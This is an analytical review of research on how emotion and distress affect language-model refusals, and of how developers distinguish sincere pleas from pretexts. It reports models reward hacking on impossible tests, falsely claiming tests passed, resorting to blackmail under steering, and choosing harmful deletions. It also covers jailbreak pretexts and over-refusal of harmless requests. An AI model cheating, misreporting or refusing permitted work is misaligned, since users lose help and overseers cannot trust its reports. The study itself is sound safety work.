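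This is good evidence that refusals depend on the words, but weaker evidence that emotion acts through them. It would be hard for a model to write a refusal for any reason if it couldn't adjust the scores of words such as "I" and "can't". When Sun and colleagues lowered arousal slightly, fixing the scores reduced refusals from 90.0% to 44.0%. That is still 18 points above the 26.0% without steering, and the gap was only 3.5 points before the scores were fixed. The steering effect therefore did not disappear, although Sun and colleagues conclude that it collapsed along with the refusals. Steering may have changed the scores before they were fixed, which would be consistent with emotion acting through the words.

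The words' positions on the two axes fit the theory only loosely. Refusal words had an average valence of −0.011 and an average arousal of −0.007, compared with 0.012 and roughly zero for compliance words. Both differences are small, and the valence gap is about three times the arousal gap. If word associations were the whole explanation, valence should have controlled refusals at least as well as arousal did.

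Models can probably reach a refusal by other routes too. The refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found is almost perpendicular to both emotional axes, at an angle of 86.5° to the plane containing them. Steering against it at a strength of 0.30 cut Llama's HarmBench refusals to 2.0%, compared with about 59% for arousal steering of the same strength. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions did not fully capture refusal in general contexts. Emotional wording could therefore change refusals through lexical mediation, something closer to the main refusal direction, or both.

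### Desperation and cheating

Emotional steering can change other unsafe behaviour too. Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts identified vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Van der Ben and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description, using short stories whose characters feel an emotion that the text never names. They averaged the activations for each emotion and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. In Claude, the vectors' main direction of variation correlated with human ratings of valence (0.81), and the second correlated with arousal (0.66).

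Steering Claude with these vectors changed its preferences and made it more likely to resort to blackmail or reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by cheating instead of doing the task. Desperation in particular increased reward hacking, and *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports that hacks driven by desperation can occur without any sign of emotion in the text.

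Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had open models each write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or any mention of cheating. For each model, they subtracted the average activations for the successful tasks from those for the failing ones to get a "going badly" vector. They then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks that it could not complete honestly because the tests contradicted each other. On one task, it cheated 97% of the time. Subtracting the "going badly" vector at a strength of 0.25 cut this to 39%, a larger drop than subtracting a desperation vector produced. On another task, adding the "going badly" vector at the same strength raised cheating from 41% to 87%.

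At these strengths, the steered model always recognised that the tests were impossible to satisfy. Steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. Doubling the subtraction to 0.50 eliminated cheating, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even just after a message that it had failed.

The honest response in these cheating cases was to report that the task was impossible, and a model under pressure did this less often than it should have. Harmful compliance similarly rose after stressful stories, but none of the cheating involved a refusal, and a model that edits a test to finish its work isn't necessarily more willing to help a user do harm.

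### Does distressed text raise arousal?

The anxious openings that Miao and colleagues used made Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B refuse more harmless requests, although anxiety is normally a high-arousal state. This contradicts the steering results only if the openings move activations up the arousal axis. No one has checked whether they do, but there is evidence that other bad news moves activations down that axis.

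Sun and colleagues placed 15 short statements of misfortune before requests, telling the model, for example, that its family home had burned down or that its sister was missing. Every statement moved Llama's activations towards lower arousal as well as lower valence, although most people would find such news alarming. The statement that caused the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. If anxious openings have a similar effect, the results agree.

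Steering with individual emotion vectors also increased refusals. The table gives Llama's own ratings of six emotions and its refusal rate on HarmBench, which was 86.5% without steering.

| Emotion added | Valence | Arousal | Refusals at 0.10 (%) | Refusals at 0.30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 93.5 | 97.5 |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 93.0 | 98.0 |
| Excitement | 0.87 | 0.93 | 90.5 | 93.8 |
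| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 90.5 | 92.5 |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 91.5 | 95.5 |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 93.0 | 98.5 |

Fear, anger and excitement all have high arousal, yet adding the vector for any of them made Llama refuse more. Sun and colleagues attribute this to each vector mixing valence and arousal. That could explain fear and anger, whose negative valence might outweigh their arousal, but not joy and excitement, which are high in both.

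The way Sun and colleagues built the axes suggests a better explanation. They first subtracted the average of all 27 emotion vectors, which removed from the axes whatever distinguishes emotional text in general from neutral text. The individual vectors still contain it. Perhaps emotional content of any kind makes Llama more likely to refuse, and arousal only affects how much. Anxious openings would then increase refusals because they are more emotional than calm ones, even if high arousal weakened the effect.

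This explanation also partly fits the results for stressful stories. Kuznetsov and colleagues found more harmful compliance after stressful stories than after relaxing ones, as the arousal axis would predict if both kinds are about equally emotional. The explanation fits the comparison with neutral texts less well, since even relaxing stories should have made the models refuse more than neutral texts did, though there was little room for such an increase to show.

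### Steering beyond the normal range

A model's response to strong steering may also be a poor guide to its response to a sentence in a prompt. Sun and colleagues, like Miao and colleagues, used a logarithmic score to compare the probabilities of refusal words and compliance words. A distressed opening raised Llama's score by 0.73, while steering it towards low arousal at a strength of 0.10 raised the score by 1.89. If the effect is roughly proportional to steering strength, the opening was equivalent to a strength of about 0.04, less than a tenth of the 0.45 used for the most dramatic results. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different word lists and requests.

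Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compared natural changes in Qwen's "going badly" signal with the artificial changes made by steering. In the ten turns before Qwen cheated, the signal rose naturally from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. The steering that raised cheating to 87% was about ten times as large. Even without steering, 73% of the runs in which Qwen did not cheat reached the signal level at which it typically cheated in other runs. The researchers therefore describe the signal as a pressure that makes cheating more likely, not a threshold that triggers it.

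Steering strengths are not comparable between models either. Sun and colleagues needed strengths about seven times as large in the Qwen models to get similar changes. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), similar strengths changed emotion-related activations by 17 units in one model and 7,591 in another. Qwen3-8B responded less than Llama to arousal steering but more to a distressed opening. It is risky to conclude much from this difference when strengths are not comparable, but it does not support the idea that arousal explains the effect of distress.

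The gap in strength can explain why steering has much larger effects than text. But distressed openings and stressful stories are both ordinary text, so the gap alone can't explain their opposite effects, which must come from differences in the text's content or position.

### Whose distress does the model represent?

An anxious opening describes the user's feelings, while a story in the system prompt has no obvious connection to the user. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found in *The Pain Axis* that models represent harm aimed at them differently from a user's suffering. They extracted a "pain" direction from 25 open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, by comparing sentences about pain with sentences about related things, such as fear and bad news. Then they measured how strongly 420 short conversations activated the pain direction and three other emotional directions.

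| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User's suffering |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 |

Scores are in standard deviations from the average of all the conversations. Ordinary conversations scored −0.35 on pain, and those with a suffering user scored lower. Repeatedly rejecting the model's work raised the pain score to +0.72, while threatening to shut the model down mainly activated fear. When the researchers rewrote insults so that users insulted themselves instead of the model, the pain score fell, even though the wording barely changed.

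If the pain direction makes models less careful about harm, it could explain why pressure on a model and distress in a user have different effects. Tagliabue and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They offered Qwen 2.5 models buttons that would delete things such as the user's photos or the model's own weights. When steered towards pain, the models chose a harmful button in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with at most 5% without steering. But the researchers had first fine-tuned these models to stop denying that they feel pain, and did not measure refusals.

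The pain direction also separates harm to the model from harm to the user less clearly than it first appeared to. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) compared the same harm aimed at the assistant, a coworker and the user. In Qwen2.5-32B, harm to the assistant activated the pain direction more than harm to the other two in only 15 of 64 layers. From the middle of each network onward, harm to the coworker or user usually activated it more. Researchers who read a single layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which layer they chose.

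In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) suggest that models may associate emotion with a situation rather than with themselves. They had models write about two meaningless "zones" and steered the models towards positive or negative valence while they processed the passages about one zone. After the steering ended, five of the seven models tended to prefer the zone with the more positive association, even when the visible text was identical in every condition. The information persisted in stored activations from earlier in the conversation. The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, which suggests that the models had stored something about the zone rather than about themselves.

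This could be how a stressful story affects a model's response to a later, unrelated request. While processing the request, the model can still draw on stored activations from the story, which might lead it to represent the whole exchange as threatening. Kuznetsov and colleagues similarly suggest that a frightening story could direct attention towards threats and away from checking the request, but they did not look inside the models.

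These experiments show that a model can represent fear or pain and that changing the representation changes its behaviour. This could happen with or without experience, so none of the experiments show that models feel anything. Berg and Kaiser say it remains unclear whether any subjective experience accompanies the states they induced. Kuznetsov and colleagues use words such as "stress" and "anxiety" as shorthand for how closely a model's output matches those ideas.

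### Distress as a sign of crisis

A simpler explanation for the extra refusals is misplaced caution around people in crisis, which would fit the models' advice to seek mental health support. A frightening story in the system prompt wouldn't trigger this caution, because it doesn't suggest that the user needs help. If the story tends to weaken refusals, that effect could then show up without extra caution to offset it.

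The models' activations give this account some support. Miao and colleagues measured a shift towards refusal in Llama and Qwen3-8B, but it was consistent only for harmless requests. If distress simply made refusal words more likely, activations for harmful requests should have shifted in the same direction. If the models were instead being cautious about a person in crisis, the effect could depend more on the request.

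Crisis responses and lexical mediation could also work together. A model that starts to comfort someone often begins with "I", as most of Llama's refusals do, and might then continue into a refusal. A comforting opening doesn't always lead to a refusal, since both models often expressed sympathy and then answered. But this mechanism could explain why distress sometimes leads to comfort without an answer.

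On current evidence, crisis caution is the most plausible explanation for the extra refusals. The stories' effect may come from arousal, from the violence they describe or from something else. Existing experiments can't show which explanations are right, because the openings and the stories differ in length and placement as well as content, and neither group of researchers measured where the models were on the arousal axis.

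A decisive experiment would use Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, which all three groups have tested. Each prompt would describe the same event, such as a house fire, as happening to the user, a colleague of the user or a stranger. The description would appear in either the user's message or the system prompt, and a dry report of the fire would serve as a control. The same harmful and harmless requests would follow each version, and people would judge whether each response helped. If crisis caution is responsible, refusals of harmless requests should rise mainly when the fire happened to the user.

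The researchers would also measure how far each version moved the activations along the arousal axis, then repeat the test while cancelling exactly that movement. If the effect disappeared, arousal would be the likely cause. If it remained, they could cancel the shift in general emotional content that the arousal axis doesn't capture and check whether refusals returned to the control rate.

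## How can a sincere request for support be told from a pretext?

Often nobody could tell a sincere request from a pretext by reading a single message. Suppose a user writes that she is terrified her former partner is tracking her, and asks where people hide tracking apps on a phone. She may be trying to find one, but a man who wants to track his former partner could send the same message, and the model cannot check who is typing.

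Partnership on AI (2026), a nonprofit that develops guidance for the AI industry, asks how developers can tell who needs help. It notes that chatbots detect and respond to risk in different, often opaque ways, and that many people who rely on them for mental health support have no diagnosis. So even a sincere user may describe their situation inaccurately.

A model could try to judge the sender's intent, or it could ignore the sender and judge what its response would let anyone do. Alternatively, its developers could choose the response that has the best overall results across everyone likely to send that message. The published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic mix these approaches.

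### Judging the sender's intent

OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Under the October 2025 edition, models should take into account any bad intentions a user reveals. In one of its examples, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb. The model should calculate it, but should refuse if the user says they want to build the bomb. When the intent is unclear and nothing else forbids a response, the model should assume the best, and it "should never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse.

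In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised these rules around five values, including harm minimisation and care, and said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. The 2025 examples are therefore probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach, though individual rules may have changed.

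An admission of bad intent is more believable than a claim of good intent, because anyone can claim to be harmless, but people rarely pretend to be dangerous when doing so gets them refused. Similarly, *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its models, says Claude should look harder at requests that would unlock riskier behaviour than at requests to be more careful. The same reasoning supports believing users who say they are young, since an adult has little to gain by pretending to be a minor. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* explains that OpenAI applies extra protections to people who say at sign-up that they are under 18.

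A plea attached to a forbidden request deserves less trust, because the user gains something if the model believes it. But the model does no harm by believing the same statement of distress when it chooses its tone or decides whether to mention a helpline. It can give the plea no weight when deciding whether to provide something dangerous and still take it seriously as a sign that the person may need help.

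OpenAI says a user's message should not change how a model interprets higher-ranking rules, even if the user argues that thousands of people will die otherwise. By the same logic, if someone threatens to hurt themselves unless the model complies, the model should express concern and offer support but not give the forbidden help, whether or not the threat is real.

Questions about intent do little to separate honest users from dishonest ones, since both can give a good reason. They also make a frightened person justify themselves before getting help. Questions about what has happened, or whether the person is safe, can help show how urgent the situation is. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* (2026), OpenAI consulted mental health professionals to help ChatGPT ask suitable follow-up questions and distinguish everyday stress from an emergency.

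A model could also act on its suspicions without asking or telling the user. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the October 2026 edition, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage is about overriding people's choices, but the warning also applies to catching liars. If a model suspects a pretext and quietly gives a worse response, a sincere user has no chance to correct the mistake.

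### Judging what the response would make possible

If a response would be safe to give anyone, there is no need to determine whether the plea is true. OpenAI's 2025 rules take this approach to detailed instructions for seriously harmful activities. A model may give a worried parent and a dealer the same overview of an illegal drug and its dangers, but it must not give either of them a recipe with exact quantities, temperatures or timings, whatever reason they give.

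In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in its Model Spec to "safe completion," according to its *Model Release Notes*. The model is meant to help as much as it safely can, instead of either complying fully or refusing outright. OpenAI researchers had introduced the method earlier that year in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Their training focuses on the safety of the response rather than on classifying the user's intent, and rewards helpfulness within that limit. They reported that it made models safer and more helpful, with the largest safety gains on requests that could serve good or bad ends.

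This approach removes much of the reward for inventing a sad story. In the earlier example, a pupil tells an AI maths tutor that she has failed two tests and cannot face a third. OpenAI gives a similar example without the distress, in which a pupil orders a tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI says the tutor should instead start working through the problem with the pupil, one step at a time. A distressed pupil might also need encouragement and a smaller first step, which is all she would gain by inventing the distress.

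OpenAI uses the same reasoning for political persuasion. In one example, a father of two asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments but not persuasion tailored to him, because otherwise people could get around the rule by "pretending to be the person they want to manipulate". The rule has to work for everyone who might copy his message, even though OpenAI has no reason to doubt this father.

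The user's stated purpose still matters for less dangerous information. OpenAI would have a model refuse to help someone get away with shoplifting, but tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, without detailed instructions. OpenAI accepts that a thief could pose as a shopkeeper, but calls this human misuse rather than a fault in the model, and relies on its usage policies, which allow it to act against the thief's account. That seems reasonable for shoplifting, because a list of methods gives a thief little that they couldn't work out alone.

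Judging only the response can prevent people who need detail from getting it. A hospital pharmacist may need figures that a model would withhold from the public, and if the rule allows no exceptions, even a sincere explanation won't change the refusal. OpenAI acknowledges this problem with information that has both good and harmful uses, and says it is still looking for the right balance.

A response can also be harmless to most people but dangerous to the person who asked for it, sometimes because of the support it offers rather than the information it contains. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulated counselling clients in *Do No Harm* and found that supportive responses can end up validating harmful beliefs or behaviour.

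### Choosing for everyone who might send the message

Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send a message, and ask which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the response. Others are fine to help with even if most senders have bad motives, because the help could do little harm.

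This replaces an unanswerable question about one person with a question about proportions, which can be surprising. In an invented example, 10,000 people each send a distressed message, and 100 of the messages are pretexts. A detector catches 90% of the pretexts and wrongly flags 5% of the sincere messages.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretext | 90 | 10 | 100 |
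| Sincere | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 messages the detector flags, or 15%, are pretexts. A model that refused every flagged message would refuse more than five sincere requests for every pretext.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result. Before the detector runs, the odds that a message is a pretext are 1 to 99. A flag is 18 times as likely for a pretext as for a sincere message (90% divided by 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 18:

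1/99 × 18 = 18/99 = 2/11

Odds of 2 to 11 equal a probability of 2/13, or about 15%. The starting odds matter as much as the detector. If 1,000 of the 10,000 messages were pretexts, the same detector would flag 900 of them and 450 sincere messages, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct.

No published figure gives the share of distressed messages that are pretexts. Real rates for a related problem are lower than the rate in the example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. OpenAI says such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are so rare. At a rate of 0.01%, a million messages would include 100 with these signs. The example's detector would find 90 of them and wrongly flag almost 50,000 other messages.

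Whether to refuse flagged requests depends on how much harm comes from helping a pretender, compared with the good of helping a sincere user. Suppose that in the invented example, helping a sincere user does one unit of good, helping a pretender does *H* units of harm, and a refusal does neither. Helping everyone in the flagged group does 495 units of good and 90 × *H* units of harm, so refusing them all is better only if *H* is above 5.5. In the unflagged group, refusing everyone is better only if *H* is above about 940.

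So the model should help everybody when *H* is below 5.5 and refuse everybody when it is above 940. The detector's result should change the model's response only between those values. This supports both OpenAI's willingness to help people who say they are shopkeepers, even though some will be thieves, and its flat ban on instructions for weapons that could kill many people.

The calculation assumes that the model must either help fully or refuse. False alarms would do much less harm if a flag led to a milder reaction. In 2025, for example, when part of a conversation showed acute distress, OpenAI was sending that part to its reasoning models, according to its release notes. If a flag did no more than that, the 495 sincere people in the example would get a slower and more careful response instead of a refusal.

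People can also adapt to the detector by rewording a plea until one version gets through. If one kind of plea works, people will share it, as they did with the plea about a grandmother. Pretexts then make up more of such messages, so a policy that was best last month may now be wrong.

Anthropic generally prefers judgment to fixed rules, but says that clear rules make sense where their absence "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation", or where mistakes would be very costly. It also warns that a rule of always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, even when that didn't serve the person, might teach Claude to put protecting itself ahead of meeting people's needs, a habit it might carry into other situations.

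Anthropic presents this as its current understanding of how training generalises. The worry is plausible, since Barmina and colleagues found that training models to refuse supportively made their responses less relevant. But a developer could set a fixed rule for when to withhold dangerous information and still leave the decision to recommend a therapist to the model's judgment.

### When the person at risk is the one asking

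Most of this reasoning depends on sincere users being safe. With self-harm, the person who needs support may also be the one who would use the information to hurt themselves. If their distress is real, the danger is greater, so sincerity can't justify giving them dangerous detail.

OpenAI's 2025 rules require models to respond to a credible risk of suicide even if the user hasn't stated any intention. In one example, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item. The model should express concern and point the user towards help. OpenAI considers it a mistake to offer sympathy and then name a shop, although the question would be unremarkable if the user hadn't mentioned losing their job.

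Some people who send that message will just be packing up to move somewhere cheaper, and may find the response baffling. But they lose little, because they can explain or look up a shop themselves, while missing a real crisis could lead to a death. Caution is therefore the better policy across everyone who might send the message, even if most of them are in no danger. The same reasoning gives much less support to the refusals Miao and colleagues recorded, such as the refusal to help an anxious user with a story about deception.

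Anthropic explains in *Protecting well being of users* that it wants Claude to respond with care when someone shares suicidal thoughts and, where possible, to point them towards a helpline, a professional, or a trusted friend or relative. This response also works if the user is pretending, because it gives them only kindness and suggestions of where to find help.

In requests about self-harm, a pretext can also hide distress instead of faking it. Someone who expects a refusal if they sound suicidal has a reason to sound calm, and may invent an innocent purpose. A detector built to catch people who fake despair would miss them.

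Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that the chatbot encouraged him and gave him harmful information, and that he got past some of its safeguards by giving untrue, harmless-sounding reasons for his questions. If so, he was using a pretext while in real danger, and sorting users into the sincere and the deceptive would not have protected him.

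In its reply that November, OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither side's account in the lawsuit is a finding of fact. Both could be partly right, because a model can repeatedly recommend help and still treat a later question as unrelated to the distress that prompted those recommendations.

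On the day the parents sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it acknowledged a related weakness. It said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer.

Digital Trends reports that by October 2026, people had filed at least 13 lawsuits alleging harm from GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired. It cautions that reported links between long conversations and deaths do not prove that the chatbot caused the deaths. OpenAI says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model.

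That is a large improvement, but a small failure rate adds up over a long conversation. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 40% of 50-response conversations would contain at least one failure. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but some users would get several bad responses.

### Signals in the request and the conversation

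The amount of detail requested is probably the most useful clue. Someone who fears that a relative is making drugs at home may need to know the warning signs and whom to call, but does not need a recipe or exact quantities. Someone using a pretext could ask only for general information to appear sincere, but the answer would then leave out the details they want.

Specificity fails as a sign of pretext when a sincere need is specific. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets may urgently want to know how many are dangerous, and a vague response could delay them. A model should immediately direct that parent to a poison line or emergency services, whether or not it gives the number. A pretext can also begin with a general question and become a little more precise with each follow-up.

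Another clue is a mismatch between the need and the request. The woman who fears that her phone is being tracked needs to find and remove the app. If she asks how to install one on someone else's phone, her fear doesn't explain the request. A model can offer help with the problem she described without accusing her of lying.

But desperate people often ask for the wrong thing. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The user may well be ill and short of money. The model should decline to help with the signature and explain how to appeal the insurer's decision or find a patient advocate. The mismatch between the user's stated need and the request justifies refusing the forgery, but it is weak evidence that the user is lying.

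Requests for secrecy also deserve attention, particularly when they come from young people. Under OpenAI's rules for teenage users, added in December 2025, models should not help conceal harm. But secrecy is a better sign of danger than of deception, and it can mislead, since a teenager with a violent parent may have good reason to hide a call to a helpline.

How distressed a message sounds is much weaker evidence. Some people write flatly in a crisis, and others sound distraught over minor problems. Someone using a pretext can imitate either style or have another chatbot write the message. Anxious wording alone made two open models refuse harmless requests more often, so models may already give tone too much weight.

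Several clues together can be much stronger evidence than one. In the invented example, 15% of the messages flagged by one detector are pretexts. If a second detector were equally good and completely independent of the first, 77% of the messages flagged by both would be pretexts. But real clues overlap. A panicking user who asks for the wrong thing may also ask for it in great detail, so treating the two clues as independent would overstate the evidence of a pretext.

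A pretext can become apparent from how a conversation shifts, even when no single message reveals it. A user might begin by talking about loneliness, move to a general question about a dangerous subject, and then ask for practical details without mentioning their feelings again. Models may be especially poor at resisting this pattern. In the Wharton experiments, first getting the model to grant a milder request raised compliance more than any other tactic.

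Sincere users change the subject too. Someone grieving for a parent may abruptly ask about bank accounts and funeral costs because they have to deal with them. The change of subject matters less than whether the new request would be dangerous given what the user said earlier, and a model can judge that only if it still has the earlier messages. It may not have them if the user opens a new chat. ChatGPT also shortens very long conversations, keeping what seems newest and most relevant, so an early mention of despair could be missing by the time the user asks a calm question.

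## How should a model decline a request from a person in distress?

People who use chatbots for emotional support often take a refusal as a personal rejection. Supportive wording may ease that feeling. In one experiment, a prompt for supportive refusals made a model refuse more harmful requests, but it also doubled over-refusal. None of the studies of supportive refusals tested whether the model would eventually comply if a user kept pleading.

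In *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, Ni and Yang (2025) argue that abruptly ending an emotional conversation can leave a person ashamed and less willing to look for help again. They suggest that a model should acknowledge the person's feelings, explain the limit plainly, take responsibility for it and offer a choice of safe next steps. The paper is conceptual, and its main illustration is one anonymous post by a user whose chatbot had seemed deeply empathetic until a safety warning interrupted.

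A softer refusal might also be easier for a manipulator to exploit. Someone could respond to sympathy by saying that a caring assistant would help, or treat the model's reasons for refusing as a list of conditions to meet. Partial help might make the model more likely to grant a stronger request, as granting a milder request first did in the Wharton experiments.

### How users and professionals read refusals

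In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 53 people in the United States, including 32 who used language models for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, such as therapists and psychiatrists. The researchers then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

In the survey, professionals and users rated examples of refusals from news reports and Reddit on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64. Together, the two groups rated the long-term effects (4.07) higher than the effects within the first few hours (3.49). These averages are all close to neutral, and the examples probably made refusals look worse than usual, since people rarely post about refusals that went well.

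In the interviews, users described hard refusals, which flatly state that the model can't help, as shaming. But one woman preferred them to soft refusals, which steer the conversation elsewhere, because she could at least tell that she had triggered a rule. She had learned to spot the stock phrases hidden in the friendly paragraphs of soft refusals, and called them camouflage.

Users also felt hurt when the chatbot misread them. One man mentioned that a single drink now made him tired, unlike when he was young, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He felt that it was no longer on his side.

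Professionals worried that a depressed person might take a refusal to mean that even the AI didn't want to help. They still generally supported referring people to human care, although one said that a bare crisis number could feel like the AI hanging up. The user who disliked soft refusals feared that a crisis line might send the police, and she found advice to take a walk insensitive to disabled people. Another user, who lived ten minutes from a crisis centre, was angry when ChatGPT told him to seek help but later decided that it had been right.

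Both groups wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation became personal, and to check what someone meant before refusing. Asking the man whether he wanted to talk about ageing, for example, would have cleared up the misunderstanding without questioning his motives. Users also preferred refusals worded as a limit of the system, not as a sign that they had done something wrong. Both groups wanted referrals that suited the person's circumstances.

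One professional suggested that a chatbot could later ask which services the user had called, relying on the user's reluctance to disappoint it. This idea is less appealing because it would use a vulnerable person's attachment to pressure them, even if the purpose was good.

A larger experiment also found that people react better to some help than to a flat refusal, although its participants were not selected for being in distress. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 participants to imagine having harmless or malicious motives and collected 3,840 ratings of responses. General information without usable detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the motive made almost no difference.

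But the partial answers in that experiment were deliberately vague and didn't mention that anything was withheld, much like the camouflage that Tang and colleagues heard about. A model can give the same general information and be open about what it is leaving out. Participants also liked full compliance best, even with malicious requests, so their ratings aren't enough to decide what a model should do.

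### Fewer apologies, more moral judgement

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models to see how the models word their refusals. Four of the models were reasoning versions of others in the set. Of the requests, 132 came from a safety benchmark and 68 from real conversations, and each was a single message with no follow-up.

The taxonomy has three layers. The first records whether the model complied fully, partly or not at all. For refusals, the second records whether the model cited its abilities, its developer's rules or the ethics of the request, or gave no reason. The third describes the wording, specifically whether the refusal is explicit and which of eleven features accompany it, such as an apology, sympathy, moral criticism or actual help with something safer.

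GPT-5.5 labelled the responses. On 77 refusals that people had also labelled, it agreed with them about moral criticism 91% of the time.

Seventy percent of the refusals gave an ethical reason, and only 6% cited the developer's rules. The interviewed users wanted nearly the reverse. The table shows the percentage of refusals with each feature for six of the models.

| Model | Apology | Moral criticism | Safer help provided |
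|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94 | 4 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 55 | 66 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4 | 61 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40 | 88 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61 | 72 | 45 |

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Some other developers' models don't fit this pattern. Qwen3-32B still apologised in most of its refusals, and the older Llama 3.1 models never did.

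Losing the apology doesn't necessarily make a refusal less kind. GPT-4o's apologies mostly came in one stock sentence, and it rarely offered anything else. GPT-5.3 provided safer help more than five times as often, in line with OpenAI's move to safe completions. The rise in moral criticism from 4% to 61% is more worrying for users who already feel ashamed. (The change also affects research, because a study that detected refusals only by searching for "I'm sorry" would miss almost all of GPT-5.3's.)

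Refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm contained the most sympathy and the least moral criticism of any group, but about 40% still contained criticism of the request. Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a non-judgmental attitude.

That 40% comes from only 15 requests, and the definition of criticism is broad. One worked example counts a refusal as criticism because it calls assisting with self-harm unsafe and unethical, even though it then urges the person to seek help. A distressed reader might take this very differently from being accused of something shameful. Li and colleagues did not test how users reacted.

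### Refusals based on crisis support

PsychoSafe, a method by Barmina and colleagues, borrows from techniques for supporting people in a crisis, including psychological first aid, safety planning for people at risk of suicide, and motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out someone's own reasons to change. These techniques all aim to acknowledge the person without endorsing the request, reduce any immediate danger, leave the person some control, suggest a concrete next step and build the person's self-efficacy.

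A PsychoSafe refusal begins with a warm but clear no. It then offers a short calming or self-help step, lists suitable services and ends with a few hopeful words.

Barmina and colleagues tried two ways of getting Qwen3.5-27B to respond like this. One was to describe the method in a long system prompt, and the other was to train the model on about 7,000 examples, which reused 14 handwritten responses. They tested both on 500 held-out requests, split equally between suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, substance use, weapons and violence.

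| Measure | Generic prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Pointed to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Used a psychological strategy (1–5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevant to the user's situation (1–5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |

The combined score rose from 71.9 to 92.0 out of 100 with the PsychoSafe prompt. Part of this gain was almost inevitable because the prompt's instructions matched the scoring criteria.

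The judge was a larger Qwen model, which Barmina and colleagues chose from three candidates because it agreed best with two human raters on 50 responses. The humans agreed strongly with each other about whether a response refused or pointed to outside help, but only weakly about strategy (0.20) and relevance (0.29), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The bottom two rows of the table are therefore much less certain than the top two.

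Training made responses less relevant because the model applied its crisis template too widely. It treated some factual questions as emergencies, and it sometimes responded to a victim or witness as if they were planning violence, encouraging them to reflect on their behaviour. A frightened witness could find that more hurtful than a curt refusal.

Supportive wording did not weaken the model's refusals overall. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, the prompted model complied with 13.6% of them, compared with 13.2% under the generic prompt. Averaged over 19 altered versions of the requests, it complied with 19.0%, compared with 25.4% under the generic prompt. Some of these versions added persuasion, such as a logical argument or an expert's endorsement, but none added an emotional plea.

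XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar. With the PsychoSafe prompt, refusals of the harmful requests rose from 63.0% to 78.5%, but refusals of the harmless ones also rose, from 12.4% to 24.0%. For anxious users, the improvement does not justify the added refusals if their tone already makes models more likely to refuse harmless requests.

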